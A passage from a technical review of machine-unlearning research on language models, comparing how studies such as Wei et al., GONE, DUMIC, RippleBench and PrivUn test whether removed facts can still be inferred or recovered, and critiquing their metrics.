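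The experiment is clean because the facts and rules are completely known, but this also limits how far its results apply to ordinary models. The models learned each fact from a fixed question during brief training. A model trained on thousands of different documents about a real family may store the connections quite differently.

### Real facts and a model as judge

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, applied the outside-reasoner test to real facts. They used YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia, and two open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. For each model, they selected 200 target facts that it had demonstrably learned.

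Nobody has a complete set of rules for facts like these, so they replaced the rules with a judge. Let G be the facts that a model holds after unlearning, each with a degree of confidence. Let J(G, *t*) be a score for how strongly an adversary can infer the target *t* from G. An unlearning method achieves *γ-knowledge unlearning* if

J(G, *t*) ≤ γ

The number γ (gamma) sets how much inferability we tolerate. The definition makes the reasoner explicit through J, which is different for a cleverer adversary. It also covers evidence that falls short of proof. The usual test, in which someone asks only about the target, is the special case where G contains only the target and the model's confidence in it.

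A researcher can't list everything a model holds, so Wei and colleagues looked for a *supporting subgraph*, which consists of chains of up to three facts that lead from the subject of the target to its object. They built it as follows:

1. Take the subject and find the people, places and things near it in YAGO3-10.
2. For each of these and each type of relation, ask the model whether the relation holds. It must answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown".
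3. Keep the fact if "Yes" is the most probable answer and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1.
4. Repeat from the new entities, and keep only the chains that reach the object.

Entropy here is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the three answers. It is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one answer, and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between "Yes" and one other answer. Before using these probabilities, the researchers rescaled them to match how often the models were right. For Llama 3, this reduced the average gap between probability and accuracy from almost 48 percentage points to about 3.

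The judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, received the supporting subgraph with the entropies and scored the target from 0 (no logical path) to 5 (very strong support). It was instructed to treat the listed facts as true, to use no outside knowledge, and to give 3 or more only if someone could reasonably infer the target.

The *unlearning effectiveness score* compares the judge's scores before and after unlearning. For each target it is

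(score before − score after) / score before

and Wei and colleagues average this over the 200 targets. A fall from 5 to 4 gives 0.2, a fall to 0 gives 1, and a rise gives a negative number. They calculated it once with the supporting subgraph and once with the target alone.

An average of relative falls does not show how many targets met any particular γ. The effectiveness is 0.4 if every target falls from 5 to 3, and also if 40% of the targets fall to 0 and the rest stay at 5. In the first case, by the judge's instructions, someone could still reasonably infer every target, while in the second, 40% of the targets are gone. For someone like Camila, the share of targets at or below a stated γ would be more useful.

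#### What counting the supports changed

The study covered 40 combinations of model, method and training format. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, training on random labels, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. The last two also train on facts to keep. Counting the supporting facts lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20% in 33 of the 40, and by more than 30% in 27.

These percentages often make the effect look larger than it was. With random labels on Llama 3, for example, effectiveness fell by 74%, but from an already very low value (0.027 to 0.007). In absolute terms, the median drop across all 40 combinations was only about 0.08, and the largest was from 0.959 to 0.658, for SCRUB on Llama 3. In five combinations, the targets were on average slightly easier to infer after unlearning than before.

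Most of the methods failed even to remove the target itself. Effectiveness on the target alone exceeded 0.5 in only 12 combinations. In ten of these, the model also changed its answers to more than 20% of questions about nearby facts unrelated to the inference. The study therefore gives good evidence that direct questions overstate removal, but less evidence about what happens after a precise removal, because the methods rarely achieved one.

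One target shows how the supports matter. B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, and the Llama 3 or Qwen model under test at first held this fact with an entropy of 0.252. After unlearning, the entropy was 1.127. This is above the cutoff of 1, so the fact counts as forgotten. But the model still held two related facts:

| Fact | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties | 0.134 | 0.512 |
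| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.110 | 0.441 |

Unlearning made the model less sure of both facts, but their entropies remained well below the cutoff. An entropy of 0.512 still means a probability of at least 88% for "Yes". From these two facts, the judge could infer that B+H created Brookfield Place.

This inference is a reasonable guess rather than a deduction, because an architect may be known for work with a property company without having designed every building it owns. Deep unlearning would not count these two facts as a leak unless someone had written a rule for them, whereas Wei and colleagues do, which seems the better choice for privacy.

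The confidence cutoff also affects the results. When Wei and colleagues changed it to keep only facts that the model was surer of, measured unlearning effectiveness rose because the judge had fewer supporting facts to use. Facts that a model holds weakly can therefore still reveal a target. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang and colleagues give each chain the confidence of its least certain fact, which is consistent with the theory of kernels.

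#### Two meanings of "recall"

Wei and colleagues also report a figure called recall, which is the share of the original supporting subgraph that the model still holds after unlearning. A high value means that most of the support has survived. This is almost the reverse of Wu's recall, which is high when most of the facts that had to be removed are gone. "Support preserved" is a clearer name for Wei's figure.

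Wei and colleagues observe that methods that leave nearby facts alone also tend to leave the supporting subgraph largely intact. This mostly holds for Qwen2.5, but the results for Llama 3 are more mixed. In ten combinations, Llama 3 gave the same answers as before to more than 80% of the questions about nearby facts but lost more than half of the supporting facts. With one version of NPO, it kept 94% of the nearby answers and only 6% of the support. Effectiveness was 0.585, the best of any combination that kept at least 90% of the nearby answers.

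The method for finding supports can only try entities and relations that YAGO3-10 contains, so it misses any chain that includes any other entity or relation. An adversary whose knowledge of the subject goes beyond YAGO3-10 could find supports that the test missed.

### Asking the model to make the inference

In several other studies, the model has to combine the facts itself. An early example is *Breaking Chains* (2024), which considers questions such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" after a model has unlearned one of the two facts needed to answer them. The paper acknowledges room for debate about how many of the linked facts a model should forget.

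Questions of this kind use the target as a step towards another answer, so they don't test whether the model can rebuild the target from its supports. If the target is that Elon Musk runs Tesla, the question might be where Tesla's CEO was born. A correct answer suggests that the target is still in the model, or that the model learned the birthplace of Tesla's CEO as a separate fact. The supports matter when the target is the conclusion. In the family example, we could ask who Camila's child is and let the model reason from her marriage to Xavier and the identity of his son.

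This second possibility matters more for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for such models as removing the influence of the forgotten data from both the reasoning and the final answer, so that the model does not reconstruct the information as it reasons. If unlearning covered only the final answer, a model could work out in its reasoning that Wyatt is Camila's child and then decline to say so.

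#### Rephrased, reversed and one-step questions

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods on three datasets. (This is a different group from the one behind *Making LLMs Truly Forget*.) Suppose that a model has to forget that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. They then ask about the fact in four other ways:

- *Rephrased*: the same question in different words.
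- *Alias*: who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?
- *Reversed*: who is the father of Prince William?
- *One-step reasoning*: when is Prince Charles's son's birthday?

The answer to the reversed question is itself a supporting fact, because anyone who knows who William's father is can work out that William is his son. The one-step question uses the target as a premise.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) found that unlearned models still recalled paraphrased answers. Their preprint of the study gives figures for 13 methods on Llama 2. They scored answers to questions about real people and things by word overlap with the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match. Models unlearned with existing methods still scored 81 to 96 on reversed questions and 80 to 99 on one-step questions. A model that had never trained on the forget set scored about 50 on each, presumably because it knew some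 of these facts from its general training.

The large gap from 50 to the nineties clearly shows that most of these models kept the information. It is less clear that they had forgotten the original question and remembered only its variants. The researchers adjusted the methods so that each did similar damage to other knowledge, which made some removals very mild. For example, Llama 2 had barely forgotten the Harry Potter books after gradient ascent, scoring 92 on the original questions and 91 on rephrased ones.

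One example does show the pattern being tested for. After unlearning with the ULD method, a model said that the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was best known for travelogues. But when asked which genre of literature he was best recognized for, it correctly answered French literature.

#### Chains in a knowledge graph

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) made models unlearn facts from Wikidata using only direct questions, then tested them on rephrased, reversed and multi-step questions. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that unlearned with questions and answers. The first four columns give the share of questions on which the unlearning succeeded, and the last shows how well the model kept unrelated facts.

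| Method | Direct | Rephrased | Reversed | Multi-step | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| In-context unlearning | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

NPO succeeded on almost two thirds of the direct questions but on only two fifths of the multi-step ones and one fifth of the reversed ones. This weakness on reversed questions is serious for deep unlearning because a reversed fact often entails the target by itself, as *m* entails *t*. The last column is harder to interpret because NPO scores well above the original model.

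Dahal and colleagues propose NEDS, which combines NPO with extra training to preserve facts closely related to the target, ten for each target in their experiments. The unlearned model gets every multi-step question wrong, but the preserved facts may include some that an outsider could combine to infer the target. Only a test with an outside reasoner could settle whether they do.

#### Six kinds of reasoning

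Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, object that earlier benchmarks rely almost entirely on chains. They add five other forms of inference:

- applying a general rule to a case
- transferring a property from one name to another name for the same thing
- finding what two things have in common
- eliminating alternatives
- reasoning backward from a denial

The study tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 500 questions of each kind built from Wikidata facts and a smaller set built from the Harry Potter books. It defines *forget quality* as one minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before, given here as a percentage.

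Forget quality varied widely with the form of the question. For NPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it was 72 on direct questions, 61 on chains, 31 on elimination and 27 on reasoning from a denial. For a method that shifts the model's attention away from certain words, it was −55 on questions that required applying a rule, so the model answered more of them correctly than before unlearning.

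Across the 18 pairs of model and method, forget quality was lower on chains than on direct questions in ten and higher in eight, so indirect questions do not always get around unlearning. This is unsurprising, since a chain has more than one link and damage to any of them can make the model fail.

Some of the harder question types may also measure reasoning. One question in the Harry Potter set gives two premises, that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person will not learn it, and the model must work out what follows. Someone who had never heard of the books could conclude that this person is not a student of Dumbledore, so unlearning should not make a competent reasoner fail the question. If many of the questions about denials are like this, a low forget quality shows that the model can still reason, not that it has kept the target.

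Qian and colleagues mention that a later version of Wu's benchmark reports success at deep unlearning as a separate measure alongside recall and accuracy. This keeps a recall of 0.8 from looking like near success when the target can still be deduced from the retained facts.

### Does a failed answer show that a fact is gone?

All of these tests treat a wrong answer as a sign of forgetting, but that sign can be weak. In-context unlearning only adds instructions to the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, yet in GONE it scored 1.00 on direct questions and 0.95 on multi-step ones. Removing the instructions would make all of the model's earlier knowledge available again.

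Changing a model's parameters to remove an answer can also leave the answer recoverable. Qian and colleagues tried three ways of recovering forgotten answers without giving the model any new facts. They sampled five answers at random instead of taking the most probable one, repeated key words from the question, and rounded the parameters to four bits, a common way to save memory. Rounding can work because unlearning often changes a parameter by less than the rounding step, so the altered value rounds to the same number as the original. Most of the unlearned models produced some of the forgotten answers, and answers to multi-step questions were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. Sampling five times gives a model five chances to guess, so this probably overstates recovery a little.

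Wang, Jing and colleagues tracked the rank of the correct answer's first word through the layers of a model after gradient ascent, and found that it rose sharply in the middle layers. The answer was therefore still available to someone who could inspect the model's internal calculations. If a company only lets users ask questions, this matters less than whether some question makes the model give the answer, but both matter if the company publishes the model's parameters.

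Scoring that compares words can make a model seem to have forgotten a fact that it has just stated. Qian and colleagues note that such scoring marks "soccer" wrong if the expected answer is "association football". In their other example, the question is what Azkaban is a prison for, and the expected answer is "magical criminals". A model that answers "wizards and witches who have committed crimes" gets a word-overlap score of just 0.12.

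Multiple-choice questions can hide differences between unlearning methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes two methods that both changed a model's answer to a question about hazardous knowledge from the correct option, B, to the wrong option, D. The methods look equally good if judged only by that choice, but the resulting models behaved quite differently when they answered in their own words.

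A model may also fail a multi-step question only because it reasons poorly. As its title suggests, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) concerns models that know both facts needed for a two-step answer but do not combine them. GONE partly controls for this by including only questions that the model could answer before unlearning, but the unlearning may have damaged the model's reasoning rather than its knowledge.

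Almost all of these errors make removal look more successful than it is. Wu's experiment is also affected, because it counts a supporting fact as removed if the model fails the question about it. If the model would have revealed that fact when asked another question, the true recall is lower. A tester can reduce the problem by asking each question in many ways, as Wang, Jing and colleagues do, and counting the fact as removed only if the model fails every version.

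A correct answer can also mislead if the model guessed it or the question reveals too much. But if a user can reliably get the right answer, it makes little difference to Camila whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

### How reliable is the judge?

The result of Wei's test also depends on how well a language model judges whether the target follows. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) prefers model judges to word overlap, which tracks factual accuracy poorly, but criticizes earlier unlearning studies for using such judges without checking their reliability. Wei and colleagues ran a small check of their judge. They read its reasoning on 50 targets and found that it never used outside knowledge. They then hid some of the supporting facts for the same targets and found that the judge's scores correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students.

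In one disagreement between the judge and a human rater, the target fact was that Gmina Cybinka, a Polish district, is in Słubice County. The subgraph contained that exact fact, and the judge gave it a 5, but the human rater overlooked it among 47 facts and gave it a 0. Some subgraphs contain 50 to 100 facts, and people are not good at searching lists that long. The human scores therefore shouldn't be treated as the truth, and agreement with them is only moderately good evidence that the judge is right.

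In another case, the target was that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The judge found no sound path and gave it a 1. A human gave it a 4, based on a chain that placed Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County in Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. The second link is false, since Pineville is a town in Mecklenburg County. Wei and colleagues present this as an inference the judge missed. But a stranger who knew a little geography would reject the chain, and the judge's low score seems closer to his conclusion.

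The judge has to treat every fact in the subgraph as true, but the model produced these facts by answering "Yes" to a long list of suggestions, and some of them are wrong. In one case that Wei and colleagues offer as an example of good judging, the subgraph listed a man's birthplace as Sohag Governorate and the governorate's location as Sohag. The judge inferred that he was born in Sohag. But Sohag is a city within the governorate, so he may have been born elsewhere in it.

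Other high scores involve almost no inference. One target was that the politician Benjamin Butler was affiliated with the Greenback Party. The judge gave a 5 because the model retained the fact that he had "participated in" the party. This should count as a leak, but it is nearly a paraphrase of the target. A method that removed all wordings of the target would score much better on such cases without removing any of the other facts that support it. The effectiveness score does not distinguish these cases from ones like Brookfield Place, so we cannot tell how much of the measured leakage came from inference.

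The judge's errors can make the effectiveness score too high or too low. If the judge misses a chain that survives unlearning, the score it gives afterward is too low, and the removal looks more effective than it was. If it accepts a false or irrelevant link, the removal looks less effective. Using the same judge before and after unlearning cancels some of the error, but only where the judge makes the same mistake both times.

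Qian and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, which is an easier task, but they instructed it to accept any response that contains the correct answer. This is risky because a model that lists every possible Minister for Magic would pass a question about which one held office.

A program that applies fixed rules, as in Wu's test, makes none of these mistakes, but it misses every inference it has no rule for. A judge can catch such inferences, and a stronger judge will catch more. Someone with a better model today might therefore be able to rebuild an unlearned fact from the retained facts, even if o4-mini gave a score of 2 in 2025.

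## Removing the supports as well: gains and losses

If someone can rebuild the target from the retained facts, the obvious remedy is to remove some of those facts too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang et al., September 2026) presents a method for choosing which ones, called DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts). DUMIC only chooses the forget set. An ordinary unlearning method, such as gradient ascent or NPO, then removes it.

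1. *Search.* Start from the subject of the target and ask the model for related facts. Check how each person or thing it names is related to the subject, and continue from there until a chain of facts reaches the target's object. If the target is that Ginny is Ron Weasley's sister, one chain runs from Ron to his father Arthur, and from Arthur to Ginny.
2. *Verify.* Have a language model judge whether the facts in each chain jointly support the target, using nothing else. Discard the chains that fail and merge the rest into one network.
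3. *Weight.* Ask the original model a multiple-choice question about each fact, and keep the facts that it gets right with enough confidence. That confidence becomes the cost of removing the fact.
4. *Cut.* Find the cheapest set of facts whose removal leaves no path from the subject to the object, and add the target itself.

A model's answers contain only part of the information stored in the model about a person. The search therefore also uses the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the model's middle layers into words, to find names missing from those answers. On Google's Gemma4-31B, this raised the number of candidate chains from 1,018 to 2,632 and the share of targets with at least one verified chain from 76% to 93%.

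### Adding up losses or ranking them

We can run the cut on the family example, using the earlier ranks as confidences: 0.9 for *m*, 0.8 for *h*, 0.6 for *f* and 0.5 for *c*. The fact *m* joins Camila to Wyatt directly, so every cut includes it. The marriage, *h*, joins Camila to Xavier, while *f* and *c* both join Xavier to Wyatt. That leaves two options:

- Drop *m* and *h*, at a cost of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.
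- Drop *m*, *f* and *c*, at a cost of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0.

The minimum cut removes the marriage and keeps Xavier's fatherhood. Safe contraction does the opposite with the same four numbers because it ranks losses instead of adding them up, so losing any number of modest facts never outweighs losing one valuable fact.

A sum depends on the scale of the numbers, not just on their order. Squaring the four confidences gives 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.25. The order is the same, but the marriage now has a weight of 0.64, while *f* and *c* together have only 0.61, so the minimum cut keeps the marriage. Safe contraction gives the same answer on either scale. As we raise the confidences to higher powers, the largest term dominates each sum, and the minimum cut increasingly depends only on the order of the confidences.

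Wang and colleagues calibrate the confidences to match how often the model is right, so the sum on the original scale is the number of correct answers we should expect the model to lose. This is a good reason to prefer that scale, although the sum treats every fact as equally useful and still counts Xavier's fatherhood twice.

In practice, the measure comes close to counting the facts removed. A fact passes the filter in step 3 only if the entropy of the model's answer is low. Even at an entropy of 1 bit, the highest threshold that Wang and colleagues tabulate, the correct answer has a probability of at least 0.5. Two such facts therefore have a combined weight of at least 1.0, and no single fact can weigh more than that, so removing two facts to keep one never lowers the cut's total weight, however confident the model is in the one.

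### Inferences that are not chains

Finding the cheapest way to break a set of kernels is NP-hard in general, but a computer can find a minimum cut quickly. DUMIC gains this speed by assuming that every inference is a chain from the subject to the object. Many inferences are not. Suppose that a model holds these three facts:

- Wyatt lives with his mother.
- Wyatt lives at 5 Elm Street.
- Camila is the only woman who lives at 5 Elm Street.

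Together, these facts entail that Camila is Wyatt's mother. The chain from Camila to Wyatt through the house contains only the second and third facts, so the judge in step 2 sees just those two and should reject them, because Camila might be Wyatt's aunt. DUMIC then misses the inference, even though dropping the first fact would have blocked it.

Merging the chains can also rule out the removal that gives up the least. Suppose the model also holds that Xavier tutors Camila's only child and that Xavier's only pupil is Wyatt. These two facts entail *t*. We could break every inference to *t* by dropping *m*, the marriage and the fact about the only pupil. The model would still hold that Xavier is Wyatt's father and that he tutors Camila's only child, who could be someone other than Wyatt. These two facts don't entail *t*, but they still form a path in the merged network from Camila to Xavier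 to Wyatt. DUMIC must cut that path as well, so it cannot choose this removal, even if the fact about the only pupil is the one the model holds least firmly.

The cut can break only the chains the search has found. On Gemma, the search produced 1,376 verified chains, while a search of a reference network that Wang and colleagues built from the Harry Potter books produced 2,794. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 2,618 and 3,197.

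### Results on two models

The reference network contains 4,122 facts from all seven books. For each model, Wang and colleagues targeted the 100 facts it knew that had the most verified supporting chains. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone (100 facts for Qwen), the targets plus every support the search found (616), and the targets plus only the supports in the cut (236).

To measure effectiveness, they gave a chain a score of 1 if the unlearned model answered a question about any fact in the chain wrongly or with "Unknown". Otherwise, the score was the relative fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. They averaged the scores over the chains for each target and then over the targets. To measure damage, they took 30 facts near each target, excluding its supports, and counted how many answers stayed the same. They also gave the models 27 reasoning tasks, on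 which the original Gemma scored 0.814 and the original Qwen 0.900.

The table shows results for gradient ascent on Gemma and, on both models, for NPO with an added penalty for losses on a retain set.

| Model and method | Removed | Effectiveness | Nearby facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO with retain term | targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain term | all supports too | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
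| Gemma, NPO with retain term | cut only | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | all supports too | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | cut only | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain term | targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain term | all supports too | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
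| Qwen, NPO with retain term | cut only | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |

Wang and colleagues tested five methods on each of two models. In all ten combinations, the cut was more effective than removing the targets alone and preserved more nearby facts than removing every support. The cut worked best on Qwen using NPO with the retain term, where it achieved most of the effectiveness of removing every support but lost far fewer nearby facts.

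Even there, an average of 0.883 falls short of deep unlearning. Qwen had about 32 verified chains per target, so a typical target could still have three or four intact, and one is enough to rebuild it.

Four of the five methods scored about 0.8 on Qwen when removing only the targets, which is better than one might expect. The choice of targets may partly explain this. The targets were the 100 facts with the most supporting chains in a single fictional world. These facts probably support one another, so removing all of them also removes many supports.

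### Removed supports or a damaged model?

The near-perfect scores on Gemma may be misleading, because a model that cannot answer anything also scores 1. After gradient ascent on all the supports, Gemma scored 0 on reasoning and gave none of its earlier answers about nearby facts. Random guessing among the options would have matched some of those answers, so a score of exactly 0 suggests that the model gave the same useless response every time.

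Gemma's general knowledge seemed almost unchanged. It scored 0.738 on a standard multiple-choice test, compared with 0.760 before unlearning. The researchers marked that test by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, whereas the reasoning tasks required it to write its answer out. Gemma may therefore have lost the ability to respond properly while keeping much of what it knew. If so, an effectiveness of 1.000 is very weak evidence that the supports were gone.

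For the less extreme results, we can estimate what indiscriminate damage would achieve. If unlearning only destroyed facts at random, leaving each one intact with probability *q*, a chain of two facts would survive with probability *q*², and effectiveness would be about 1 − *q*². We can use the share of unchanged nearby answers as a rough value for *q*.

For NPO with the retain term on Gemma, removing every support left *q* at 0.196. Random damage would then score 0.96, so the actual score of 0.999 is hardly evidence of a precise removal. With the cut, *q* was 0.844 and the score was 0.583, compared with 0.29 for random damage. On Qwen, the cut scored 0.883, compared with 0.21 for random damage. Longer chains would raise these random-damage estimates somewhat because they have more facts to lose, but at three facts per chain the Qwen estimate is still only 0.29. The cut on Qwen clearly damaged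 the supports much more than their surroundings.

Some of the cut's advantage came from training on more examples. Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only forget set for Qwen to 236 examples, the same number as in the cut. This produced between a third and three quarters of the improvement, depending on the method. The cut was still more effective by 0.033 to 0.167, but it preserved fewer nearby facts in every case. Comparing the cut with the same number of randomly chosen supports would show how much the minimum cut contributes.

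The training method also matters. Engineers often save computing power with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. When Wang and colleagues used LoRA to remove only the targets from Qwen, three of the five removal methods had negative effectiveness, meaning the model became more confident of the supporting chains. Removing supports as well raised all five scores, but they ranged from −0.051 to 0.789.

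The gains also shrink as the number of targets grows. With full training on Qwen, the average effectiveness of the cut was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. The average for one method, a simplified version of NPO, fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found fewer of the chains for the additional targets. Two hundred facts is a small number for a company that handles public removal requests.

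### Damage that fades with distance

The table shows that a model also loses facts outside the forget set, although DUMIC's calculation of losses assumes that it does not. If those additional losses followed logical relations, removing a target would tend to weaken its supports, and much of the work of removing them would already be done.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of such losses. Some are unavoidable, because a model could rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces of knowledge unless those pieces are removed too. Others are incidental, as when a model loses two topics together only because the same texts mention both.

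To map the losses, they began with WMDP, a benchmark of expert-written questions about hazardous knowledge, and extracted 584 topics from its biology section. For each topic they retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and had a language model write questions from them, 352,961 in all. They define the *ripple effect* at distance *x* as the average loss of accuracy on topics at that distance from the target:

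R(*x*) = average of [accuracy before − accuracy after] over topics at distance *x*

A program turns each article into a list of numbers, and distance here depends on how similar two articles' lists are. For the article on influenza B, the nearest articles include the one on influenza A, and those ranked beyond 500th include one on a database program.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each method reduced accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all the loss shrank with distance. It shrank smoothly for ELM, but TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. The curves for ELM were almost identical on three other model families, which suggests that the pattern depends more on the method than on the model.

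Performance fell much less on the nearest topics than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of the underlying concepts. That is plausible, but the WMDP questions may also be harder than questions written from an encyclopedia, so moderate damage would affect them first.

The absolute size of the losses is less certain than the way they fade with distance. About 82% of the correct answers in the new questions are B or C, so a damaged model that always answered C would score 44%, while one that always answered A would score 10%. This imbalance could distort comparisons between methods, but it is less likely to explain why the damage fades.

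Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is not entailment. Articles about two viruses may be very similar even if neither supports any fact in the other. Supporting facts usually concern similar topics too, so the curves cannot show whether a model loses them more readily than other closely related facts.

### Personal data and gradients

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations directly in *PrivUn*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron that US regulators had made public. They then applied 19 unlearning methods to part of the personal data in the emails, such as people's email addresses, and examined how this affected the rest of that data.

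Using gradient ascent to unlearn a fifth of the records also removed almost all of the model's ability to answer questions about the others. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 14.5% of direct questions about the personal data. Afterward, it correctly answered 0.49% of the questions about the targeted records and 0.43% of those about the other records.

For each of the untouched records, the researchers measured how much less probable the personal detail had become, and checked which of three relations to the removed records predicted the fall. After gradient ascent, the correlations were as follows:

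| Relation to the removed records | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| similar gradients | 0.73 |
| similar activity in the last hidden layer | 0.36 |
| closeness in the network of who emailed whom | −0.05 |

A gradient is the direction in which training on a record changes the model's parameters. With NPO, the correlation for gradients was lower, at 0.55.

A short calculation explains why gradients should matter. Let *g* be the average gradient of the loss on the records to be removed. One step of gradient ascent moves the parameters θ to θ + η*g*, where η is a small number. For any other record *x*, the loss then changes by approximately

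L(*x*; θ + η*g*) − L(*x*; θ) ≈ η *g* · ∇L(*x*; θ)

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the personal detail, so the left side is exactly the amount of forgetting. The right side is η times the similarity of the gradients. So for a single small step, the two measures are almost the same thing, whatever the records are about. In the experiment, the relation still held fairly well after many steps.

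Chen and colleagues contrast personal data with general knowledge, where they expect forgetting to spread along logical connections. Their experiment does not establish this contrast. An employee's address cannot be inferred from whom they emailed, so the email network contains no facts that would support a belief about an address. In addition, the calculation applies to both kinds of knowledge.

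These records are also less isolated than the paper assumes. A model that had never trained on the emails could produce 13% of the personal details after training on just 50 examples. Many company email addresses follow a pattern, which would explain this. Anyone who knows the pattern and an employee's name can work out the address, so the pattern is a supporting fact.

The same paper gives a clearer example of forgetting without entailment. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the birth dates and birthplaces of invented authors, and it answered 42% of the questions about them. After gradient ascent on a fifth of these facts, it answered none, including those about the other authors. One author's birth date doesn't entail another's, but the facts have the same form, which probably gives them similar gradients. Similarly, most of the damage in Wu and colleagues' family experiment fell on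 facts of the same type as the target.

Chen and colleagues count this spread as a success because they want to protect all the personal data, and they make use of it. Removing a tenth of the records, chosen for the similarity of their gradients, protected the data against retraining about as well as gradient ascent on a random half. The same spread would be a serious loss for a company that has to remove one author's birthday and keep everyone else's.

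Whether a support disappears with the target depends on how the model stores the two, not on whether one entails the other. *Wyatt's mother is Camila* entails that Camila's child is Wyatt, but training on one sentence may change the parameters in a different direction from training on the other. NPO's poor results on reversed questions in GONE fit this explanation. The minimum cut could account for this by giving a higher weight to a support whose gradient resembles those of many facts worth keeping.

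### Spreading through a hierarchy

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning with editing on 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters. They changed one fact in each of four subjects, such as the year scientists discovered the DNA double helix, and then asked questions at three levels, from the broad ("What is the DNA double helix?") to the specialized. The number of training examples ranged from 1 to 10,000.

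In open-ended answers, they classified the failures of each approach:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact remains | 20% | 35% |
| Related facts change by mistake | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the effects of editing spread too far and those of unlearning don't spread far enough. Their comparison is only indirect evidence about contraction, because their unlearning method trains the model to give a new answer, which makes it, like editing, what logicians call revision.

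Their measure of spreading also favors this conclusion. They use accuracy on multi-step questions for both approaches, but they count wrong answers after an edit as spreading too far and right answers after unlearning as not spreading far enough, so the same accuracy can support opposite complaints. Many of the accuracies are close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and they come in steps of one twenty-fourth, so each was apparently calculated from only 24 questions.

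The levels are not a logical hierarchy either. Changing the year the double helix was discovered should not change what it is or how it influenced medicine, so unlearning that leaves those answers alone works as a good contraction should.

When removals were made one after another, accuracy on questions about the first fact fell from 54.2% after one removal to 27.2% after five. With five successive edits, it fell only from 55.0% to 53.5%. Luo and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that each removal disturbs connected knowledge, including the results of earlier removals.

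### Protecting the neighbors

NEDS, the method that Dahal and colleagues proposed with GONE, is meant to limit the damage by training the model to keep related facts, called *anchors*, while removing the target. On the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, NEDS succeeded on all direct questions and scored 0.839 for retaining unrelated facts, compared with 0.717 for plain NPO. On reversed questions, however, its success rate was only 0.562, compared with 0.730 for NPO. Anchoring may also have protected some of the supports.

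These figures are little evidence of what happens to the facts closest to the target. Dahal and colleagues tested retained facts from which no chain of up to three steps led to the target. This is a fair way to choose facts that a removal should not damage. But closely related, harmless facts, such as the job of a woman whose child a model must forget, could still suffer. In a separate analysis, the facts whose internal representations were most similar to the targets kept an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the least similar.

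On another benchmark, RWKU, the share of correct answers about neighboring facts fell from 90.7% to 57.7% after NEDS, but only to 86.7% after NPO. NEDS also removed more of the targets than NPO did. Dahal and colleagues attribute the loss to neighbors being entangled with the target. A simpler explanation is that for this test they trained the model to retain general abilities rather than facts near the target, so little in the training helped preserve those facts.

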